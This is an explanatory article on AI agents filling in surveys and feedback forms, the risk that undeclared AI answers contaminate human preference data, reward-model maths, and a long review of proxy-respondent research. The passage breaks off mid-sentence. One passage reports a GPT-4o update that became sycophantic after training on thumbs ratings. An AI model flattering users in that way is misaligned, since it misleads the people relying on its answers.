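# AI agents that answer surveys and feedback forms, and their effect on human preference data

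## What counts as human preference data, and how can AI answers get into it?

Human preference data are records of what people like, choose or approve of. AI developers use them to train models, to rank models against each other and sometimes to write the rules a model should follow. The records are useful because each one reflects a person's judgement. It is now less safe to assume this, because AI systems can supply some or all of that judgement, often without leaving any sign that they did.

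ServiceNow, whose software runs the help desks of large organisations, sells a feature that uses AI to draft answers to satisfaction surveys. When a help desk closes a ticket, the person who raised it receives a short survey, which many people never fill in. *Platform Propose survey responses agentic workflow*, a ServiceNow product page updated in April 2026, describes how one AI agent collects the ticket details and survey questions, and another drafts answers from them. The person then gets an email with the suggested answers and a link to accept them, but can still fill in the survey by hand.

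If the person clicks the link, the company gets a satisfaction score under that person's name. An AI agent inferred the score from facts such as the ticket's priority, its closing notes and how often somebody reopened it. The score is the same whether the person read it and agreed or just wanted the email gone.

Browser agents, which operate a web browser on a user's behalf, can do something similar with any "How did we do?" form that appears at the end of a task. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that Chrome's built-in agent aims to get the user's confirmation before certain actions, including sending communications. By contrast, a group at MIT found no requirement for user approval in one widely used tool, and no disclosure to websites, according to the AI Agent Index's entry *Browser Use*. Website operators see clicks and form entries that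 look like a person's.

Judgements reach AI developers through a few channels, as forms, votes and clicks. A help-desk survey is also a form, but it rates a help desk rather than an AI model.

### The channels

The most expensive channel is paid comparison. A developer hires a data vendor, whose workers hold conversations with a model, see two possible answers and mark the better one. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard method of training a model on people's judgements), gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract, with data arriving in weekly batches over six weeks. Workers may mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers have tended to reduce this to a simple choice between the two answers before training. The judgement is only relative, so the chosen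 answer can still be wrong. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected the data. Nobody outside the companies can therefore check how much of the judging people did themselves.

Products are a cheaper source of preference data. Chat applications show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer, and sometimes offer two answers side by side. Some companies use these clicks only to compare versions of a model, while others train on them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25, 2025 added a training signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept the model from flattering people, and it began to withdraw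 the update three days later. Nobody has suggested that AI agents pressed those buttons, but the episode shows how directly casual clicks can affect the behaviour of a widely used model.

Public leaderboards collect votes from anyone who visits. On Arena, the best-known of them (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a visitor types a request, two unnamed models respond, the visitor votes, and the site then reveals the names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. Developers also test unreleased models there under code names, and Arena shares conversation data with them to help them improve those models. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 3 million votes in total on over 400 public models. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes,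 and typically gets more, before it joins the leaderboard.

Finally, research panels keep pools of people who take studies for pay. Their traditional customers are academic researchers, and their selling point is that participants are real people. The panel company Prolific, for example, has advertised "100% human, ID-checked participants" (quoted in Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*). AI developers have also used panels to gather the public's views on how a model should behave.

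Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes how, in October 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited about 1,000 American adults through the survey company PureSpectrum and asked them to help pick rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. After moderation, 275 statements remained. The researchers merged overlapping statements, kept those that both opinion groups revealed by the voting supported, and trained a test model on the resulting "constitution". Roughly half of its ideas matched those in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written.

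OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes an exercise that used examples instead of rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four candidate responses to each, and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the results with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It adopted some of the changes suggested by the disagreements and deferred or rejected others. Anthropic has since interviewed 81,000 users of its model Claude, but to learn how they use it and what they think about AI rather than to write rules.

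### From choices to scores

A developer cannot ask a person about every answer a model produces during training, because there are too many. The usual solution is a reward model, which is trained on preference data to score another model's outputs. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes the standard recipe, which has four steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the developer stores each pair as one chosen and one rejected answer.
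2. Engineers take a language model and add a small final layer, so that it produces a single number, the score, for any prompt and answer.
3. They adjust this model until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.
4. The finished reward model then scores fresh answers from the main model, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

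P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.33), or about 0.75, so people should choose A about three times in four. Scores of 102.1 and 101.0 would give the same result, and equal scores give one half. If a third answer, C, scores −0.1, the difference between A and C is 2.2, so A should beat C about nine times in ten, even if nobody compared the two directly.

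Training works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For every pair in the data, the engineers compute a penalty equal to −ln P(chosen beats rejected), then adjust the reward model to make the average penalty small. With A and B as above, a person who picks A adds a penalty of 0.29, and a person who picks B adds 1.39. The surprising choice also has three times as strong an effect on the gap between the scores as the expected one. Arena uses the same formula to rank whole models instead of single answers.

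The formula does not depend on who made the choice. A person's considered judgement counts as one comparison, and so does an AI agent's click. A thousand clicks from copies of the same agent count as a thousand comparisons. If the source of an answer matters, somebody has to record it before this stage.

### Three kinds of AI answer

An AI-assisted answer is one that a person submits after an AI model supplied or shaped its content. The person who accepts ServiceNow's draft gives one, and so does a paid rater who pastes two responses into a chatbot and asks which is better.

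A delegated answer is one that an AI agent gives for a real person who asked it to. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, describes its working prototype of such an agent in *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents*. A customer tells the agent, "Tell AcmeShop their packaging was hard to recycle." The agent turns the sentence into the fields the company's support system expects, asks the customer for any missing details, and submits the result.

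An invented respondent is an AI agent that answers as a person who does not exist. Someone who runs fifty panel accounts creates fifty invented respondents by having a model make up an age, a job and a set of opinions for each.

Who submits an answer is a poor guide to whose opinion it is. The Consumer Reports agent submits the form alone, but the complaint about the packaging is the customer's. In the ServiceNow case, the opinion may have come entirely from the ticket, even though the user clicks the button in person. For both assisted and delegated answers, it matters more whether the AI had the person's own words, a record of their behaviour, or only the question to work from.

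Rilla and colleagues use the term "LLM pollution" for any involvement of large language models in online tasks meant to measure human responses. In partial mediation, participants use a model for some of the work, such as translation, wording or advice. In full delegation, an agent completes a whole study with little or no human oversight. Rilla and colleagues treat these as a continuum with no clear cut-off. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) uses the same division and ranks settings by risk. Text-rich tasks are the riskiest, with reported use of language models in crowd work of this type approaching one third. Browser-based cognitive experiments are becoming vulnerable, and supervised or identity-vetted studies are safer. Paid comparisons of long chatbot answers seem to belong near the risky end, unless the vendor watches its workers closely.

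Rilla and colleagues sort cases by how much of the work the AI did. Their category of partial mediation matches AI-assisted answers well enough, but full delegation includes both delegated answers and invented respondents. It covers the person who lets an agent finish one tedious questionnaire, participants who instruct a model to adopt a persona, and third parties who could run agents across many studies at once. That grouping is reasonable for a researcher who wants untouched human behaviour, because all of these responses are equally useless for that purpose. For preference data, however, it obscures the difference between a person who has preferences, which the agent may report well or badly, and a persona that has none.

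Both taxonomies also include spillover, in which people change their own behaviour because AI is around, or because they suspect it is. Rilla and colleagues describe three forms. Anticipatory spillover occurs when participants cooperate, trust or confide differently because they suspect that their partner in an experiment is a machine. Residual spillover comes from earlier use of chatbots, whose phrasing people may carry over or deliberately avoid. Normative spillover is a change in what people think is acceptable. It presumably makes the other problems more common, since a rater who believes that everyone uses a chatbot has less reason not to use one. Spillover can distort a dataset even when AI supplied none of the answers, so filtering out AI answers cannot remove it.

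### Why two of the three resemble proxy response

Survey researchers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. A proxy respondent answers a survey on behalf of someone else, called the target person. An answer that people give about themselves is a self-report. Surveys accept proxies partly because some target people are too young, too old or too ill to answer, and partly because interviewing one person about a whole household costs less than interviewing every member. Proxies tend to rely on what they have seen and what others have told them, and have less access to the target person's feelings.

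A delegated answer has the same structure, with the agent as the proxy. The agent works from what it can observe, such as a ticket, a purchase history or one sentence of instruction. Its answer can be right or wrong because it is meant to represent a particular person. A researcher can ask that person the same questions and count how often the answers match. AI-assisted answers fit the comparison more loosely, because the person is present and can overrule the draft, though they may simply approve it.

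An invented respondent does not stand in for a real person, so its answer cannot be an accurate or inaccurate report of anyone's view. At most, a researcher can check whether the average answers of many invented respondents match those of a real population, which does not test the accuracy of any individual answer. Decades of research on the accuracy of proxies may therefore apply to assisted and delegated answers, but not to invented ones. In practice, the recipient can find it hard to tell the difference. The Consumer Reports prototype did not link feedback to a customer's account, and a company that receives feedback in that form has no direct way to tell whether an agent is acting for a real customer.

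Even where AI agents are comparable to human proxies, they differ in two ways. Survey organisations choose to accept human proxies, so they can know which answers came from one, whereas an AI agent's answer may be submitted as an ordinary self-report. A human proxy also answers for only one household, while one AI model can answer for thousands of unrelated people and may repeat its usual mistakes for all of them.

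### Declared AI feedback

Developers openly train models on AI judgements on a large scale, and none of this is an objection to that practice as such. Declared AI feedback consists of preference labels that developers knowingly obtain from an AI model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the earliest well-documented case at scale, a model reads two answers and a principle from a written list, then picks the answer that fits the principle better. Anthropic trained the test model in its 2023 exercise this way, so the public chose the principles by vote and an AI model applied them to individual answers.

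AI labels are attractive largely because they are cheaper. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* puts the price of a human comparison in 2026 at $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, against less than one cent for an AI label. His rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" while AI labels are "low-noise and high-bias". People disagree with one another and make slips, but these tend to average out over many labels. A model's errors don't average out, because it makes them consistently.

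A developer who knows which labels came from a model can plan around that, for instance by sending hard cases to people and easy ones to the model. Undeclared AI answers prevent this and defeat the purpose of paying for human data. The price gap between human and AI labels, which is at least a hundredfold, gives paid raters an obvious temptation to let a chatbot do the work.

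## How closely do people's answers for someone else match that person's own?

The Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, has long accepted proxy answers. Its files record whether each adult answered the questions about work themselves or someone else answered for them. The IPUMS CPS archive's page on this field, *UH_LFRESPD_B1*, lists it for samples from 1994 to September 2026.

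Survey organizations accept proxy answers partly to save money. *Self/Proxy Respondent Rules and Data Quality* (Biggs, 1992), a review for Statistics Canada, describes an American experiment in which strictly requiring people to answer for themselves raised data collection costs by 4% to 6%. Proxies also let a survey cover more people. *An Experimental Comparison of Telephone and Personal Health Interview Surveys* (Thornberry, 1987) gives an example with 1,500 households. If each household supplies data on one adult, the survey's average has a sampling variance of 0.00097σ², where σ² is the variance of the answers across people. If one person in each household reports on every adult there, the survey covers about 3,000 people and the sampling variance drops to 0.00051σ², which cuts the margin of error by more than a quarter for little extra cost.

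Surveys also accept proxy answers because many people don't respond. According to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*, the Current Population Survey's response rate fell to 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history. A willing relative can make an interview possible when it would otherwise not happen, though perhaps with more questions left blank. In one American survey that Biggs cites, 22% of proxies didn't give an hourly wage, compared with 10% of people answering for themselves.

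Finally, some people cannot answer for themselves. Over 35% of stroke patients cannot consent to emergency treatment because of trouble with thinking or language, according to *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues, 2013). Someone else, usually a relative, has to decide for them.

Researchers judge proxies by asking the proxy and the target person the same questions separately and comparing their answers, or by checking answers against a record, such as a benefits file. Comparing the two people's answers measures agreement, but they can agree on something false. Records come closer to measuring accuracy, but no official record exists of what a person thinks of the president or would want after a stroke. For preferences like these, the person's own answer is usually the only standard.

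A person's own answers are an imperfect standard, because people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again. Biggs summarises a study of repeat interviews about employment, in which 2% to 4% of answers changed when people answered for themselves both times. This rose to 3% to 7% when a proxy gave one of the two answers, and 6% to 12% when two different proxies answered. The 2% to 4% range is probably too low, since people may remember and repeat their first answer. A proxy who matches the target person 95% of the time on such questions may be doing nearly as well as anyone could.

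### Four measures and one example

Bryant and colleagues interviewed 200 patients who were in a Michigan emergency department for reasons other than a stroke, along with a companion each patient had named as a surrogate. Each patient chose between treatments in four imaginary strokes while the companion was out of the room, and the companion then went through the same scenarios. The first scenario offered a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Both people said yes to the drug in 191 pairs, and both said no in one. They disagreed in the other eight pairs, with only the patient saying yes in four and only the companion in four.

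Percent agreement is the share of pairs that match: (191 + 1) / 200 = 96%.

Kappa asks how much of that agreement goes beyond chance. Here 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of companions said yes. If the researchers had shuffled the companions and paired them with patients at random, the expected agreement would have been

0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.951

Kappa is the agreement above this level, divided by the most that anyone could achieve above it:

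κ = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

So the companions achieved less than a fifth of the possible improvement over random pairing. Agreement across the 200 pairs is high because nearly everyone wanted the drug, but kappa is low because the companions could hardly tell who didn't. Of the five patients who refused the drug, only one had a companion who predicted the refusal.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Bryant and colleagues think kappa understates agreement here, so they also report AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is 0.96. Which measure is more useful depends on the purpose. A hospital that wants to know what most patients would choose can rely on the 96%. A doctor who wants to find the rare patient who would refuse gets almost no help from the companion, and kappa reflects that better.

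Correlation measures how far two sets of answers rise and fall together, from −1 through 0 to 1. With yes coded as 1 and no as 0, it is also 0.18 in this scenario. Researchers mostly use it for quantities and ratings, where it doesn't register a constant gap between the two sets. If every wife said her husband had exactly two more drinks a week than he reported himself, the correlation would be 1, even though no pair of answers matched.

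Proxy bias, the average difference between the proxies' answers and the self-reports, reveals that kind of error. If b is the number of pairs in which only the proxy said yes, c the number in which only the patient did, and n the total number of pairs, then disagreement is (b + c) / n and bias is (b − c) / n. In the first scenario b and c are both four, so disagreement is 4% but bias is zero, and a survey answered entirely by proxies would have found the right percentage.

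In the other scenarios, the alternatives to the drug were a procedure to remove the clot, a standard clinical trial, and an "adaptive" trial, which assigns more patients to whichever treatment is doing better. The percentages and biases below come from the study's counts.

| Choice offered | Patients saying yes | Companions saying yes | Agreement | Proxy bias | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, or no treatment | 97.5% | 97.5% | 96% | 0 | 0.18 |
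| Clot removal, or drug | 9.5% | 5.5% | 87% | −4 points | 0.07 |
| Standard trial, or drug | 21.5% | 13.5% | 74% | −8 points | 0.11 |
| Adaptive trial, or drug | 58% | 50% | 49% | −8 points | −0.02 |

The two trials have the same bias, although agreement differs by 25 points, so the agreement rate can't be used to tell how wrong an average will be. The companions' confidence was also a poor guide. For the adaptive trial, they predicted the patient's choice no better than chance, yet they rated their certainty that the patient had made the same choice at 7.5 out of 10.

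Giving the majority's answer for every patient would have beaten the companions in every row, matching 97.5%, 90.5%, 78.5% and 58% of patients. This method requires knowing the majority's answer in advance, but it is a useful baseline for any proxy, human or AI, because a high match rate may require no knowledge of the individual. The companions received the scenarios in the same wording as the patients, so some may have given their own choice instead of predicting the patient's.

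Percent agreement also depends on how finely a question divides the answers. In a British survey that Biggs describes, husbands and wives disagreed about income in over 65% of cases when their answers had to match to the pound per week, but in 20% when the researchers used £50 bands.

### Couples

Partners who live together should make good proxies. Sudman, Bickart, Blair and Menon tested this with 200 couples in Champaign County, Illinois, and published the results in a chapter of Schwarz and Sudman's *Autobiographical Memory and the Validity of Retrospective Reports* (1994). *Cognitive Dynamics of Proxy Responding* (Schwarz and Wellens, 1994) reproduces the correlations between people's answers about themselves and their partners' answers about them. The averages were as follows.

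| Questions, and how the researchers divided them | Telephone: more | Telephone: less | Face to face: more | Face to face: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, by how much the couple discussed it | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Attitudes, by how much the couple discussed them | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Behaviour, by how much the couple did it together | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.29 |

Talking about a subject is associated with slightly better agreement, and doing things together with a larger improvement. But a correlation of 0.49 means that one partner's answers account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's (0.49² = 0.24). The correlations also varied widely around the averages. Among subjects that couples discussed more, the telephone correlation was 0.84 for opinions of the National Rifle Association but 0.26 for opinions of the Ku Klux Klan. Almost everyone may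 dislike the Klan, which would leave little variation to predict, much as in the first stroke scenario.

The attitude figures may overstate how well proxies know their partners' views. Partners tend to share opinions, so a proxy who just gave their own view would often be right. Couples who agree to take part may also be unusual. Schwarz and Wellens expected to recruit 200 couples for their own study in Germany by asking 1,200 survey respondents, but very few volunteered once they learned that the study would measure agreement within the couple. The researchers had to recruit through several more surveys, and the 271 couples who finished agreed more than couples in other samples.

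### Medical surrogates

The largest body of paired answers comes from medicine. When a patient can no longer decide, most American states direct doctors to a relative, who must by law choose what the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, describe a systematic review of 16 studies that tested whether surrogates can do this. The studies collected 19,526 paired responses from 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, using 151 hypothetical scenarios. More than 90% of the scenarios concerned life-saving or life-sustaining treatment. Surrogates correctly predicted the patient's choice about 68% of the time.

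For a yes-or-no decision, 68% accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by default, and in several studies doctors were less accurate than either.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule based on what most people want, which used no knowledge of the individual patient. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where the comparison was possible, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and surrogates, who knew the patient personally, in 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates beat their overall average.

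The review found that talking beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate, though some individual studies found that it did. According to *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 1994 study of 50 pairs linked prior discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. In another study, of 60 pairs in 1997, surrogates who heard the patient discuss his or her values with a member of the study team predicted better than those who had not. Both studies are small, and the first shows only an association, since families that discuss death may differ in other ways. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, summarises the later evidence: discussion may not make surrogates much more accurate, but it does make them less likely to say they don't know, so it may increase their confidence more than their knowledge. Given the 1997 result, a structured conversation just before the prediction could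 still work better than families' own conversations over the years.

All these scenarios were hypothetical, since nobody can ask an unconscious patient what he or she wants. A surrogate under the strain of a real emergency could predict the patient's wishes less accurately.

### The selection problem

Paired studies are expensive, so much of the older research compared the answers of people who spoke for themselves with the answers that proxies gave about other people. It is a basic mistake to attribute the whole difference to the proxies, because they usually answer for people who are out, ill or unwilling, and such people differ from those who answer for themselves.

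The raw gap between proxy reports and self-reports can overstate proxy error or hide it. People with jobs are less likely to be at home, so proxies will report more employment even if every answer is correct. Conversely, suppose that people with proxies have 25% more illnesses than people who answer for themselves, and that proxies fail to mention one illness in five. If the people who answer for themselves report 100 illnesses, proxies for an equally large group will report 125 × 0.8 = 100, so the two groups will look identical.

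*Response Errors in Labor Surveys* (1987), a Census Bureau paper on men's earnings, found signs of both real differences between the groups and differences in how accurately they reported. Researchers can try to separate the two by comparing similar people. *Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes* did this for a survey of people on Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older and disabled people. Those over 85 and those with dementia were more likely to have a proxy and to have health problems, so the researchers matched people on such characteristics before comparing their answers. However, matching can only account for differences that a survey has recorded.

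### Checking proxies against benefit records

Moore (1990), in *Proxy Reports*, used records to test whether proxies are less accurate than people answering for themselves. The data came from a large Census Bureau survey of income and benefits, in which proxies gave about a third of the interviews. Government agencies supplied lists of everyone who had received payments from eight programmes in four states, so Moore could detect both benefits that the survey missed and benefits that it recorded for people who hadn't received them. The analysis covered about 7,550 people for federal programmes and 5,200 for state ones.

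He found only weak signs that proxies did worse. In six of the eight programmes, proxies consistently missed more of the true recipients than people answering for themselves did, and all five statistically significant differences were in that direction. But only one programme, a cash benefit for poor families with children, showed a significant gap in both of the survey's first two rounds. For Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled, proxies missed slightly fewer recipients.

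Differences between people who have proxies and people who answer for themselves can make proxies look more accurate than they are. In the first round, people answering for themselves failed to report food stamps in 25% of cases where they had received them, and proxies failed to in 36%. But when all mistakes are counted, self-respondents had the higher error rate, 1.4% against 0.9%. This is because most mistakes involve recipients, and only about 2% of the people with proxies received food stamps, against 5% of those who answered for themselves.

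Moore also looked for conditions that should have made proxies worse. The gap between proxies and people answering for themselves did not widen when the question concerned four months ago instead of the previous month, or when the household had three or more members. He suggests that neither group searches its memory very hard. If both estimate from partial knowledge and rules of thumb, people answering for themselves gain little from knowing more.

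These results undermine the idea that proxies explain the survey's poor data. If everyone had answered for themselves as accurately as the existing self-respondents did, the survey would still have missed about a quarter of food stamp recipients. But the results do not prove that proxies are as good as self-respondents. The first-round food stamp figures include only 36 recipients with proxies, too few to detect a moderate difference reliably, and nobody assigned proxies at random.

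### Choosing the respondent at random

Mathiowetz and Groves (1985), in *The effects of respondent rules on health survey reports*, dealt with selection by choosing respondents at random. In half the households in a 1979 telephone version of the American National Health Interview Survey, the interviewer asked for one randomly chosen adult, who then answered for everyone. The people who answered for themselves and those who had a proxy should therefore have been equally healthy on average.

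The proxies reported *more* illness. Thornberry's report on the experiment gives figures for households with at least two adults. Self-respondents reported 102 days in bed per 100 people per quarter, and proxies reported 227. Proxies also reported more acute illnesses, 119 against 98, and more visits to the dentist. But they reported fewer chronic conditions: 34% of self-respondents reported having them, while proxies reported them for 30% of the people they answered for.

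The random selection was imperfect because some of the people chosen never took part. Women made up 56% of the self-respondents but 46% of the people with proxies, and young adults made up a smaller share of the self-respondents. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds that a person had any reported days in bed were still about twice as high when a proxy answered.

The experiment shows a large difference in reporting, but not which group was right, because Mathiowetz and Groves had no records to check the answers against. Earlier checks against medical records had found that people generally forget health events, so researchers often treat a higher count as a better one. By that standard the proxies' answers were better, but the proxies may equally have exaggerated or moved older illnesses into the period in question. Mathiowetz and Groves suspected that the questionnaire mattered most.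 It asked about each family member separately, whereas the usual face-to-face version sometimes asked whether "anyone in the family" had seen a dentist, which makes it easier to forget someone who is absent. A face-to-face experiment in 1972 had found the opposite, with more events reported on eight of ten measures when nearly all adults answered for themselves.

More recent studies also find proxy bias in different directions. *Proxy Responses for Mass Drug Administration Coverage Surveys* found that, in Burkina Faso, Malawi and Uganda, the odds that a person was recorded as having taken a preventive drug were 1.7 times higher when a proxy answered. *Do Estimates of Women’s Control over Income and Decisionmaking Vary Across Nationally* cites evidence that proxies underreport employment, and that men underreport what women in their household own. The proxy bias measured in one survey is therefore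 a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of the bias in another.

A study would need both random assignment and reliable records to establish how much accuracy a survey loses by accepting proxies. Mathiowetz and Groves had random assignment and Moore had reliable records, but neither study had both. *Is a Proxy Response Good Enough?* (2020), another Census Bureau paper, still treated it as an open question whether one household member's answers are comparable to those each member would give.

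## Which questions suffer most when someone else answers?

Patient experience surveys are the closest match in proxy research to the feedback forms AI agents now fill in. In these surveys, people judge a service they have used, and relatives often answer for the patient. A 2001 Medicare survey that drew 110,215 responses had 23 fairly factual questions about people's care and four that called for an overall judgement. Proxies' overall ratings averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of similar people who answered for themselves. Their answers to the factual questions differed less.

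This gap is modest. If ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 had a standard deviation of two points, proxies would score the same care about 0.4 points lower. Nobody would notice this on a single form, but it could reverse the order of two health plans with similar averages if one had many more proxies. Spouses did better than other proxies, giving ratings close to those the patients would probably have given.

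Some patients answered for themselves but had help with reading, writing or translation. Their answers showed a similar pattern, about half as large. This matters for AI-assisted answers because such helpers have no obvious reason to change what the patient thinks. Patients may answer differently when a relative is listening, or helpers may tidy up what they hear. People who need help may also differ from other patients in ways the survey didn't record. ServiceNow's agent drafts the answers, which is far more help than reading the questions aloud, so AI assistance could have a larger effect.

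The estimates depend heavily on the method. Elliott and Chong first analysed the Medicare responses with ordinary regression, adjusting for age, health and education, and found that proxies lowered overall ratings by 0.37 standard deviations and factual answers by 0.12. But many people who answered for themselves were too unlike those with proxies to make a good comparison. When Elliott and Chong gave more weight to those who resembled the people with proxies, the gaps shrank to 0.17 and 0.04, so more than half of the apparent effect on ratings had come from comparing different kinds of people. Proxies still lowered ratings more than factual answers, and the relative difference grew.

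### Do proxies always rate care lower?

Proxies in other surveys don't consistently give lower ratings. *Patient-reported experiences with hospitals* (Bjertnaes, 2014) used a survey of patients from all 61 hospitals in Norway. Before matching, proxies' scores were lower on nine of 12 indicators. After Bjertnaes matched the 734 patients who had proxies with 734 similar patients who had answered for themselves, the proxies' scores were lower on three indicators and higher on one. The largest gap was 4 points out of 100.

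Roydhouse, Gutman and colleagues (2017) found gaps in both directions in one survey of cancer care. Of its 6,471 respondents, 16% were proxies. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, proxies scored medical care 1.3 points higher than patients did, but nursing 2.8 points lower and coordination of care 3.0 points lower. Proxies' overall ratings of quality did not differ significantly from patients' ratings. This is almost the reverse of the Medicare result, where overall ratings showed the larger gap.

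Even small gaps between proxies' and patients' answers can make comparisons unfair if some places use more proxies than others. In the cancer survey, proxies made up 6% to 28% of respondents, depending on the study site. With a gap of 3.0 points on coordination, the site with the most proxies would score about 0.7 points lower than the site with the fewest, even if their care were identical.

These studies all compare different patients. *The potential impact of proxy reports for symptom experience and care quality* (Roydhouse, Gutman and Teno, 2023) instead uses data on 83 people with advanced cancer and their caregivers, who judged the same care separately. The pairs answered once after diagnosis and again after treatment. The percentages below come from the first round.

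| Answer | Patients | Caregivers | Agreement | Kappa, first round | Kappa, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient has some distress from pain | 52% | 59% | 83% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Oncologist's care is excellent | 80% | 77% | 78% | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Top score for communication | 69% | 58% | 70% | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Top score for help with symptoms | 67% | 64% | 65% | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Most of the caregivers were the patient's partner, 95% saw the patient every day, and 63% always came along to appointments with the oncologist. Yet in the first round, their answers on all three ratings of care matched the patients' about as often as if they had given the top score every time. On pain, the caregivers matched 83% of patients, while always giving the more common answer would have matched only 52%. The caregivers' ratings of care matched the patients' more often in the second round. The improvement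 was clearest on help with symptoms, where they matched 76% of patients and always giving the top score would have matched about 60%.

Distress from pain is subjective too, so subjectivity alone cannot explain why ratings of care had lower agreement. Pain is often visible, and patients talk about it. Part of the difference is due to the kappa paradox. On AC1, the measure Roydhouse and colleagues prefer, pain and overall quality both scored 0.67 in the first round. In the second, pain scored 0.86 and overall quality 0.70.

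The direction of the bias changed between rounds within these 83 pairs. Caregivers gave fewer top scores for communication than patients in the first round (58% against 69%) but more in the second (53% against 49%). Roydhouse and colleagues also cite earlier paired studies in which proxies were more satisfied with care than patients were. A developer therefore cannot assume that stand-ins give lower scores, or correct their scores by adding a fixed amount.

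Averages over a whole survey may still hardly change. *Analysis of Case-Mix Strategies and Recommendations for Medicare Fee-for-Service CAHPS* (Elliott, Hambarsoomians and Edwards, 2005) found that proxy status made only a small difference in Medicare's system for adjusting scores. PRC, a survey vendor, reports that a 2021 experiment with the main American hospital survey found no effect on scores from allowing proxies. These averages are a poor guide to individual answers, because opposite errors can cancel out and most patients still answer for themselves.

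### Facts, abilities and feelings

There is fairly good evidence that answers to factual questions stay about as accurate when someone else gives them, at least when that person is a spouse. Wehby, Jones and colleagues (2016) checked survey answers about hospital stays, outpatient surgery and doctor visits against Medicare claims for 3,229 older people. Spouses' answers differed from the claims about as often as the answers of people responding for themselves.

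Todorov and Kirchner (2000), in *Bias in proxies' reports of disability*, compared self-reports with proxy reports in a large American health survey. The gap between the two was smaller for disabilities that non-experts rated as more observable and more "interactional", which presumably means that they affect dealings with other people more. These two ratings accounted for more than 60% of the variation between disabilities in this gap.

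How visible a disability is may explain the size of the gap between proxy reports and self-reports, but not its direction. Compared with self-reports, proxies underreported disabilities for people aged 18 to 64 and overreported them for people 65 or over. Todorov and Kirchner also compared people who had all reported the same disability themselves in one phase of the survey, some of whom had a proxy answer for them in the other phase. They found the same basic pattern, so differences between the people with and without proxies are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Proxies may have relied on what they expect of a person that age, which would make them more likely to overlook a disability in a 40-year-old and to assume one in an 80-year-old.

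*A pilot study among older adults of the concordance between their self-reports* compared older people's answers to individual questions with those their spouses gave for them. Judging by the percentages, the study included about 50 couples, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Question | Options | Same answer | Spouse gave a worse answer | Spouse gave a better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
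| Health now | 5 | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Vision now | 5 | 27% | 35% | 38% |
| Hearing now | 5 | 36% | 41% | 22% |
| Memory now | 5 | 33% | 22% | 45% |
| Health compared with a year ago | 3 | 70% | 18% | 12% |
| Memory compared with a year ago | 3 | 76% | 12% | 12% |

By comparison, 85% of couples agreed on whether the person had spent a night in hospital in the last two years. Part of this difference is due to the number of options. Two people who choose at random will match half the time on a yes-or-no question, a third of the time with three options and a fifth with five. On an index where 0 is random choice and 1 is perfect agreement, current health scores 0.45 and change in health 0.55, a small difference. Current memory scores 0.18 and change in memory 0.63. A spouse can apparently tell that someone's memory hasn't changed much without knowing whether that person would call it "good" or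 "very good".

Vision had the lowest agreement, at 27%, hardly better than picking one of five answers at random. Most mismatches were by one step, though, and they went about equally in both directions. A survey of these couples that used only the spouses' answers would therefore have produced roughly the right average for vision but the wrong answer for nearly three in four people.

*Differences in proxy-reported and patient-reported outcomes* shows the same thing in a matched comparison of Medicare beneficiaries. It compares 7,780 reports from people answering for themselves with 7,780 from proxies for similar people. Because the two groups contain different people, the study can measure proxy bias but not agreement. The table gives some of its results, with the ratio of the two groups' percentages and the difference between them.

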